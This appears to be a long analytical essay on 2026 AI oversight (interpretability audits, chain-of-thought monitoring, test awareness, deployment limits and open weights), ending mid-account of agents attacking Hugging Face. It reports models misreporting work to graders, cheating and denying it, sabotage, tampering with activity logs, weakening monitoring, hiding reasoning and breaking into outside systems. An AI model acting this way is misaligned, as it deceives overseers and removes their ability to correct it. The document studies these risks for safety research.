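A saboteur is easier to find when it isn't hiding what it does. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human auditor with an automated assistant studied the behaviour of five models and correctly identified three as saboteurs. Nobody had trained those three to conceal what they were doing.

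### Checks on new models

Developers now also use interpretability in safety testing for some models before release. The idea is an old one. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* says that Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, hoped developers could look at what a model had really learned before deploying it, and try again if it had learned the wrong thing.

By 2025, researchers were already using a simple method in which they give a model two similar prompts, one of which includes a statement that it is being tested, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is a rough pattern for "this is a test", which they can add or remove. If the model behaves worse without the pattern, it behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's use of this technique on a Claude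 Sonnet model, where it worked better than more complicated methods.

In 2026, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, to help check Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

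The case of Mythos Preview is closer to what someone searching for hidden plans would look for. The model was told to complete a task without macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. Its visible output gave no reason for this. The descriptions of its activations referred to someone grading the work, and to the line as a way to mislead them.

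Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than its output showed. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed signs that it knew it was being tested 16% of the time, though its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations with users. These percentages are better for comparing tests than for measuring what the model believed. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs of awareness in the activations than in the model's output, apparently because they sampled only fifty points in responses thousands of tokens long.

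The descriptions are also sometimes false. They can mention a phrase that isn't in the text, or a king who doesn't appear in a passage about a dynasty. Researchers can catch such errors by rereading the text, but they can't check a statement about what the model was thinking this way. So they look for themes that recur over many tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods. The tool also takes too much compute to monitor everything a model does, because it writes about 500 tokens for each set of activations it reads.

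### Whether anyone could rely on it

Optimists start from the access that Ngo described. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argue that being able to read every weight gives us an advantage over AI that no one has over a human mind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that seeing inside models well enough might let developers find and block all the tricks that make a model ignore its safety training, instead of discovering them one at a time, as they must today.

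A model's weights alone don't reveal its goals, but access to them lets researchers run experiments that nobody can run on a person. For example, they can replace the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, restore the original and try again with another state, as often as they like. They can also run the experiments on a copy that never learns about them.

The tools have still disappointed some of the people who built them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. The tests included harmful requests disguised in ways the detectors had not seen in training, and harmless requests that looked dangerous. The researchers compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the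 results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough.

The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector using a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit the examples it was trained on. One using about twenty features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the real activations, so the autoencoder apparently lost information that mattered. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool for jobs such as finding errors in datasets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise got similar results from simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Kantamneni was later a lead author on the natural language autoencoder paper.

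This detector works very well and takes so little compute, which is good news for monitoring. But a probe learns from labelled examples, and while harmful requests are easy to collect, nobody has a collection of genuine plans by an AI to take over. Researchers would have to train the probe on staged plans and hope that real ones looked similar inside the model.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Nanda's team now picks problems where it can check whether a method helps with today's models.

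The main reason for doubt is that proving something is absent is very hard. Each tool captures only part of what a model computes, and a hidden plan could be in the rest. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the same problem for audits in general, since an auditor who has found three faults can't tell whether there is a fourth. It also warns that human auditors may be unable to keep up as developers produce more models with more to check in each.

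Tools can also find things that aren't there. Standard methods have produced statistically impressive explanations of how a language model judges the mood of a sentence, even though the model's weights were random and it had learned nothing. Newer tools may be more prone to this error. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* argues that a language model trained to describe activations is powerful enough to add information of its own, and is as hard to understand as the model it describes. A capable enough AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool couldn't read them.

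These tools are still useful because developers can combine them. If a probe and a behavioural test each miss a fifth of hidden plans, and their failures are unrelated, only one plan in 25 gets past both. But a system that was deliberately hiding its plans would try to defeat both at once. Nanda and the optimists disagree mostly about how much assurance to expect. Several imperfect checks could make concealment risky for an AI at about human level, but they would provide much less protection against a superintelligence, which might understand the checks better than the people who designed them.

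Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that a developer might detect a bad goal without being able to remove it. Anthropic could deal with the replies in Russian because it traced them to a faulty batch of data. But if influence helped with many different tasks, a tendency to seek it might come from training in general, and there would be no batch to delete. If the developer kept retraining the model until the detector no longer flagged the goal, the retraining might hide the goal instead of removing it, so a clean result would be less reassuring after each attempt.

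To block the fourth step of Ngo's argument, though, people only have to keep a misaligned AI from taking control, not repair it. Switching it off would be enough if the warning came early enough and its owners believed it. With present tools, the warning might consist of a few machine-written sentences that could be made up, plus the results of whatever other tests the auditors had managed to run. A company probably wouldn't give up its best model on that evidence.

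## Transparency: reading a model's written reasoning and behaviour

Interpretability requires special tools, but anyone can read what a model writes. In 2020, GPT-3 normally went straight from a question to an answer, so nobody could see how it got there. Since 2024, developers have used large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, gives observers evidence that hardly existed when Ngo wrote.

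### Why the text is useful, and how it can mislead

A model's chain of thought is informative because the model has to use it to solve long problems. A network can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence for each token it writes. To solve a problem that takes more steps than that, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people use paper to multiply large numbers. So if a harmful plan takes many steps to work out, some of those steps should appear in the text.

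An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests instead of the program. The edit might look like a repair in the record of its actions, but the agent may have written in its reasoning that the tests are too hard and that changing them would be quicker. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. People can't read all of this reasoning, so developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning and stop it before it does harm.

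In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body) and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They described monitoring models' written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity. They accepted that some misbehaviour would escape it, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. They also asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions might affect it.

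UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought can be incomplete evidence, because the model may do part of the work in its activations and write down only the rest. It can also be unfaithful, giving a different reason from the one that produced the answer, like Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

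*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, argues that for most practical purposes a model's written reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, because a monitor only has to work out what the model is going to do and whether it will cause harm. If an agent writes that it will delete a log to save space, but really wants to hide a mistake, the monitor still learns that it is about to delete the log.

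Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the chain of thought as something a model learns to use to produce good output, so it need not include what a monitor would want to know. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating but stop writing about it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has therefore committed not to apply this kind of direct training pressure to the reasoning of its leading models.

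AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how long this source of evidence might last. It drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities about auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Jordan Taylor's personal view was that oversight at the time was "not great, not terrible". The report concluded that much of this oversight work depends on conditions that will probably deteriorate unless somebody intervenes.

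AISI then tracked these foundations in its tests of new models. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Forty minutes of unwritten work

AISI tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. It rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a student who does well in mathematics competitions would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

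*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar estimate using a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and causal reasoning. It put Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This range is less certain than it looks, because Astra solved nearly every task and the researchers could only produce a figure by assuming that it would fail every problem of some much greater length. Even so, progress has clearly been faster than the same researchers expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that models would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

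Models still need text for their longest work. METR reported a 27-hour time horizon in November, about forty times AISI's 40 minutes, although METR's tasks were mostly in software and AISI's were in mathematics. An AI planning a campaign lasting weeks would probably have to write much of the plan down. But a harmful decision can take far less time than the work it affects. A programmer who spends a week writing a program needs only a few minutes to decide to leave a fault in it.

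AISI also explicitly told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models also evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones.

OpenAI uses "controllability" to mean a model's ability to shape its own reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI tested this with instructions such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words, and found that models did it badly. Forkast reports that controllability soon rose, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, Astra, when comparing reasoning of the same length.

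A model that can write in lower case on request can't necessarily hide a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether greater controllability makes models harder to monitor. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about monitoring, after which some models obscured their reasoning. Skill at starting sentences in a prescribed way predicted which models would do this, but skill at changing the case of letters did not. Some instructions in controllability tests are therefore much better evidence than others of whether a model will obscure its reasoning.

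Developers have confirmed the general trend. According to The Stack, OpenAI's safety report on Astra described a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its earlier models. OpenAI had seen no sign that Astra could conceal one line of reasoning inside text about something else. Such concealment would be a more serious problem, because it could let a model hide long plans as well as short ones.

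OpenAI also stressed that its worrying results came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Weaker monitoring makes it harder to confirm that they are getting safer.

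### What is driving the change

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for causes of changes in monitorability at each stage of a model's development. They measured how well models reason without text and how well models control the text they write. An increase in either ability should make monitoring harder, though neither is a perfect measure of monitorability.

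Models got better at reasoning without text as they got better at predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge collection of writing. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. Wang and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

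The result about pretraining is the most troubling, because no developer is likely to give up better prediction just to keep a model's reasoning in writing. Better prediction is the aim of pretraining, and much of a model's general ability comes from it. A developer could more easily avoid a risky design or take more care when training on other models' writing.

Redwood Research (2026) warns that two design changes could each rapidly make monitoring much harder. Most current models carry a long calculation forward mainly by writing it out in words. A network with "opaque recurrence" would instead feed its activations back into itself, so it could think for many steps without writing anything. AI agents could also exchange activations instead of written messages.

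### Tests that models recognise

People can also judge a system by what it does rather than what it writes. But developers mostly study behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave as its testers want. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies, such as unrealistic data from a simulated tool, can reveal the test.

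AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. A model may wonder whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. But models can also recognise tests without mentioning it in their reasoning, as Anthropic found when it examined Opus 4.6's activations, and counts based on the text alone will miss those cases.

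Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in one in ten of the situations it takes to be real. If it can't recognise tests, it has less than one chance in 30,000 of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving. If it recognises 95 of the tests and behaves well in all of those, its chance rises to about 59%. A perfect record would therefore be very strong evidence against this kind of misalignment if the model couldn't recognise tests, but very weak evidence if it recognised most of them.

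Models can make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In an AISI cyber test, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the software site GitHub was probably real, but apparently still thought the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore not always evidence of bad intentions, though it can do just as much damage if it affects real people.

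As well as running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and while its own staff use them, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work avoids the problem of test environments that look artificial. But the model then has real access when it misbehaves, so the monitor has to catch it in time.

### Ngo's missing warning signs

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo points out that people can study a series of AI systems over time, not just the latest one. If systems slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, that is clear evidence that more intelligent systems will too. Early attempts would probably be clumsy, and people would catch them while the systems were still weak.

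He then describes how this could fail. If every AI that realises treachery is possible also realises that it would not work yet, none will try it until one expects to succeed, and that attempt might be the first sign of trouble that anyone sees.

Warnings are more likely if models think of deceiving people before they can judge their chances of success, because their early attempts will be bad. Repeated failures by successive models, especially in attempts that a more careful schemer would never have made, would support the hopeful view that warnings will come. Models that considered deception, decided that someone would catch them, and then behaved well would count against that view. Misbehaviour that disappeared from tests as models got better at recognising them, but continued in real use, would also count against it.

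Good behaviour alone can't show that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model that was waiting for its chance would behave well too. Ngo pointed out that observing behaviour can't identify unsafe plans until they affect it. Chains of thought partly solve this problem. If a model writes that it could copy itself but should wait until the monitoring is weaker, people are warned even though it has done nothing wrong. That is a strong reason to value readable reasoning, but deciding to wait takes very little reasoning. A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything could presumably decide to wait without writing that down either.

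There have been many visible warnings so far. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models UK AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. In other tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its reasoning.

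Some of this behaviour occurred outside researchers' tests. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work, and agents broke into outside companies' systems during 2026. OpenAI said the agents' reasoning remained readable when they tampered with the records, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered the reasoning.

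These cases show that AI systems do not always wait until deception is likely to work, so the most pessimistic version of Ngo's worry, in which no system reveals its deception early, already looks wrong. But in most of the visible misbehaviour, the model was taking a shortcut to finish a task or get a better score. A model might be careless about such shortcuts and still be cautious about trying to gain power, where failure would have much worse consequences for it. The record is also biased towards systems that misjudged their chances, because a system that waited would not appear in it.

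There is some evidence on the other side, though it is only a lack of observed misbehaviour. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but reported no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A patient, misaligned AI might underperform spontaneously to look less dangerous than it is. Models have since become better at recognising tests and at reasoning without text, so a similar result today would be less reassuring.

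The recent improvements are hard to interpret for the same reason. Opus 4.7 did not appear to share Mythos Preview's tendency to sabotage, and Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol. Better training is probably the simplest explanation for both results, but better concealment would produce the same scores. The best way to tell the two apart is to examine the models' reasoning, which is becoming harder to read.

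### Whether readable reasoning can be kept

One technical remedy is to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* did this by encouraging a model's chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about its eventual output. In models whose reasoning had become less informative, in some cases because of training pressure from a monitor, the method restored much of what had been lost. It also made ordinary models' behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks. However, the method is designed for reasoning that leaves out useful information, and a model deliberately hiding something would be a harder case.

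Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote when Astra came out that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". People who want to preserve it disagree about how much to require of developers. Redwood Research wants companies to report regularly on whether their designs allow hidden reasoning or hidden communication, and outsiders to verify the reports. AISI prefers to develop shared standards with the industry and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

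The 2025 paper on monitorability, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki helped write, asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models can be monitored. Pachocki has since warned against a race into unmonitorability. The European Union already goes further than the paper, because its code of practice makes such a report a filing to the EU's AI Office (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) take a firmer position, arguing that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that more capable AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

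Others expect readable reasoning to disappear even if every developer tries to protect it. They think monitoring will get harder and may be unable to do its present job within a year or so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor reasoning. It adds that this loss might sometimes be justified. For example, rewarding a model for good reasoning steps could make it safer, even if the training made its reasoning less revealing.

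The pessimists are probably right that a model's written reasoning will reveal less over time, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. But AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning, and slowing the decline would leave more time to develop replacements.

Rules could fairly easily discourage networks that reason internally for long periods without writing it out, and forbid training that teaches models to hide incriminating thoughts. Rules could less easily stop models from getting better at unwritten reasoning as pretraining improves. OpenAI's 2025 study suggests a partial solution, which is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer in text. Such a model can be about as capable as a larger one and easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power for each answer. If only one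 company did this, it would have higher costs than its rivals.

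## Constrained deployment: the kinds of limit and what the market has allowed

Ngo's third condition is constrained deployment, which means limiting what an AI can do. People can do this even if they can't tell what the AI intends. Circumstances limited the stone-age traveller, but an AI is software, so somebody has to impose the limits. *AGI safety from first principles* gives the example of an AGI that runs on secure hardware and may take only pre-approved actions, such as answering questions.

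### Four separate limits

A developer can limit who uses a system, what actions it may take, how many copies run and on what hardware, and who holds the weights. Tightening one limit doesn't necessarily tighten the others. For example, a bank might let thousands of employees use a model that can only answer questions, while an AI company might let only three engineers use one that controls a data centre.

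Limiting users means checking customers' identities or admitting only a few trusted organisations. This mainly slows a gradual takeover, because fewer companies and ministries come to depend on the AI. It does little against a sudden breakthrough, because a misaligned AI may then need no users beyond the developer's staff. Screening can fail when a customer resells access or someone steals an account. Even when it works, it only keeps out people who would misuse the AI, and doesn't make a misaligned model safe for trusted people to use.

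The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detecting misuse matters more than refusing requests. If refusals are the only obstacle, someone who wants help with a weapon needs to get past them only once. If the developer also knows its customers and investigates suspicious use, that person has to escape notice with every request.

Limits on actions hinder both kinds of disaster. An AI that may only answer questions can't run a company, order laboratory supplies or rent computers. But people act on answers, and a chemist who follows an AI's recipe may not understand it well enough to recognize its purpose. Permissions also tend to cover more than anyone intended, because a tool as general as a command line can do almost anything on a computer. Requiring a person to approve every step is safer but slow. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day and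 a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than eight hours, and most people would stop reading carefully long before the end.

A cap on the number of copies of an AI helps most against a takeover that depends on a breakthrough, because it limits how much research a misaligned AI can do before others catch up. It also slows a gradual takeover by limiting how many jobs AI can fill. The cap fails if the AI gets its weights onto computers that nobody is monitoring. It may also rise, because better software fits more copies onto the same chips and customers will pay for them.

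Whoever holds the weights can set or remove all the other limits. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps against both kinds of disaster, and it lets the developer withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. But if the weights are stolen even once, or published, the developer can't take them back. Secrecy can also leave one company as the sole owner of the most powerful technology in the world, which is how the older breakthrough scenarios begin.

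### How many copies one training run pays for

The hardware that trains a model can afterwards run many copies of it, and a rough calculation shows how many.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token of text, and running the finished model takes about 2. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, then runs copies that each process 50 tokens a second. For each parameter:

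- Training takes 6 × 20 trillion = 120 trillion operations. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that is about 13.9 million operations a second.
- Running one copy takes 2 × 50 = 100 operations a second.

Dividing 13.9 million by 100 gives about 140,000 copies. The number of parameters cancels out, so the answer is the same for a small model and a huge one:

copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

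Each copy would process about 4.3 million tokens a day. Chan and colleagues count a person's working day of research as 500,000 tokens. At that rate, 140,000 copies could do the daily work of about 1.2 million people, provided the model was good enough at all of it.

The calculation counts only arithmetic. Chips also need memory for the weights and for a record of what each copy has read and written so far, and fetching this data often takes longer than the arithmetic. Hardware therefore usually works less efficiently when a model is writing than during training. Long inputs reduce the number of copies further, because the model has to process a whole report before it can answer a question about it, and each new token then takes more work. But even if these limits cut the number of copies tenfold, the developer could still run 14,000 on the day training ended.

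A shortage of hardware currently limits AI deployment, partly as a deliberate cap would. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Nobody chose this limit for safety, though, and the largest data-centre companies are trying to remove it. They have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out.

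### An assistant on every phone

Ngo thought AGI would be significantly safer if it ran on secure hardware and could take only pre-approved actions, but that these limits were less likely in a competitive market. Judging by the trends of 2020, he thought it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI personal assistant on their phone.

He was right about the direction. More than a billion people now use AI, though that is still only about one person in eight, and people disagree about whether any current system is an AGI. Developers sell agents that browse the internet, write and run programs, and work through other people's software. They have not confined their main products to answering questions on isolated computers, and a developer that did would probably lose customers to its rivals.

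An assistant on a phone usually just passes messages to and from a model in the company's data centre, so even with a billion users, the company still holds the weights and can monitor the model, change it or switch it off. Companies with popular assistants have almost abolished limits on who uses AI and greatly loosened limits on what it does, but they have kept control of the weights. Open-weight models loosen all four limits.

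### Holding models back

But some developers also restricted access in 2026, giving certain models only to selected users or keeping them for their own staff, mainly because the models had become dangerous enough to need such limits. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards at this level.

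In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and admits more as it learns how the model behaves. If the model has cyber capabilities, early access also lets the makers of browsers and operating systems use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, treats the time until open-weight models catch up as the time defenders have to prepare. A staged release is therefore of limited use if repairs take a year and open-weight models catch up in six months.

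OpenAI has also considered releasing what a model makes instead of the model. Its safety statement, quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, mentions sharing "tools, systems, or technologies developed by the AI rather than the AI itself". For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and everyone else got the proof but not the model. This works very well for mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof. It would work less well for a new drug or a large program, where a flaw could stay hidden for years.

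Some people in the industry want to go further. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future models of this kind for internal deployment (the developer's own use) and sell the public narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Others want the companies to stop training new models.

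### Why internal deployment is not constraint

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal deployment tightens only one of the four limits, the one on users, and it can loosen others. Staff want the model to speed up their research, so they have reason to give it access to the company's code and computing clusters, and perhaps to let it run experiments on its successor. A company with no outside customers could also run copies of the model on all its hardware. The model would also be working inside the one organisation that has to store its weights.

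Internal deployment slows a gradual takeover, because hospitals, armies and other companies can't come to depend on a model they can't use. It helps much less against a breakthrough, which needs only one very capable AI with good tools and plenty of computing power. It also reduces the number of people who might notice something wrong. Internal tests can also use weaker safeguards than customers' versions have. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards when they broke out of a cyber evaluation and into another company's systems.

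Companies have started to treat using a model internally, before release, as dangerous in itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by outsiders and misalignment on a much larger scale.

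OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) moves the starting point even earlier, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. They are needed at this stage because a model in reinforcement learning already acts, often with real tools, before anyone has decided to deploy it.

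### How far behind open models are

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave expected open-source distribution to spread advanced AI widely. Ngo replied that the gap between the best systems and the ones anyone can get is what matters.

Gleave was largely right about distribution. On 1 September, the top four models on a leading index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). "Open" here means only that people can download the weights, which is enough to run and modify a model. None of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

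Researchers measure the gap Ngo asked about by finding how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model scored as well as a version of Claude that was 64 days old. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates, some for cyber skills alone.

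| Date | Ability | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General | Raschka | 3 months |

AISI measured that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. The tests differ too much to show a trend within 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities open models have or lack.

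The true gap is probably larger than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference may arise because outside companies run the open models badly. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models.

A delay of a few months creates a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time horizons. If horizons double every 5.5 months, the best closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it can do tasks 2.3 times as long. If a developer's internal model is another three months ahead, it can do tasks about four times as long as the best open model at that faster rate.

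So the gap is still substantial by Ngo's standard. His reply is strongest for a breakthrough, in which a misaligned AI has to outdo every rival. A gradual takeover depends on how much of the economy relies on AI, and a company can come to rely on a model four months out of date as easily as on the newest.

Some harms from open-weight models don't depend on how far those models trail the best closed one. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. For such harms, the gap only determines how long people have to prepare. The model's own safeguards offer little protection after that, because anyone with the weights can usually train away its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

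### Open weights and concentrated power

The political case for open weights is that nobody should own access to a technology this important. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares the present to the years when one company tried to control how people reached the web. It also points to users that no large company would serve, such as a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for its own language. People who run a model themselves don't have to send their data to its maker, and the maker can't change or withdraw the model. Much interpretability research also needs access to the weights.

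People who want to publish model weights can also make a safety argument. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's current weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries have better ones. Barak accepts that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. He thinks humanity can survive some misaligned systems if many actors have superintelligence and the aligned systems have more computing power. He doesn't claim that this requires publishing weights, but keeping them secret makes a single owner more likely.

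The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, said that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

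Barak's argument also gives less support to open weights when the danger is misaligned AI rather than a human tyrant. Copies of one open model share its faults, so a thousand owners of the same misaligned system wouldn't provide independent checks on it. Published weights also don't come with the hardware to run them, so a large company might run 140,000 copies of the same model that a small company runs fifty copies of.

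An open model far behind the leaders is less dangerous, but it is also a poor counterweight to them. One close enough to check their power could do most of the same damage, and no one could withdraw it. Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to release model weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. As of August, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly didn't cover open ones.

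*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a compromise between publishing the weights and telling the public nothing. The public would know what the newest systems can do and could criticise the people making decisions about them. Outside scientists would do alignment research on those systems and examine the safety case, but terrorists would not have the weights. The essay argues for this much openness because even well-meaning people who controlled AGI would be tempted to abuse their power. Scrutiny would make abuse harder to hide and might expose a misaligned model before it could act. But outsiders would have no AI of their own to resist with, so they would still need some way to make the company stop.

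## Constrained deployment: how the limits held in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things that the people running them had not allowed. Most of this happened in tests and training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to break into a practice program through one particular flaw while isolated from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities.

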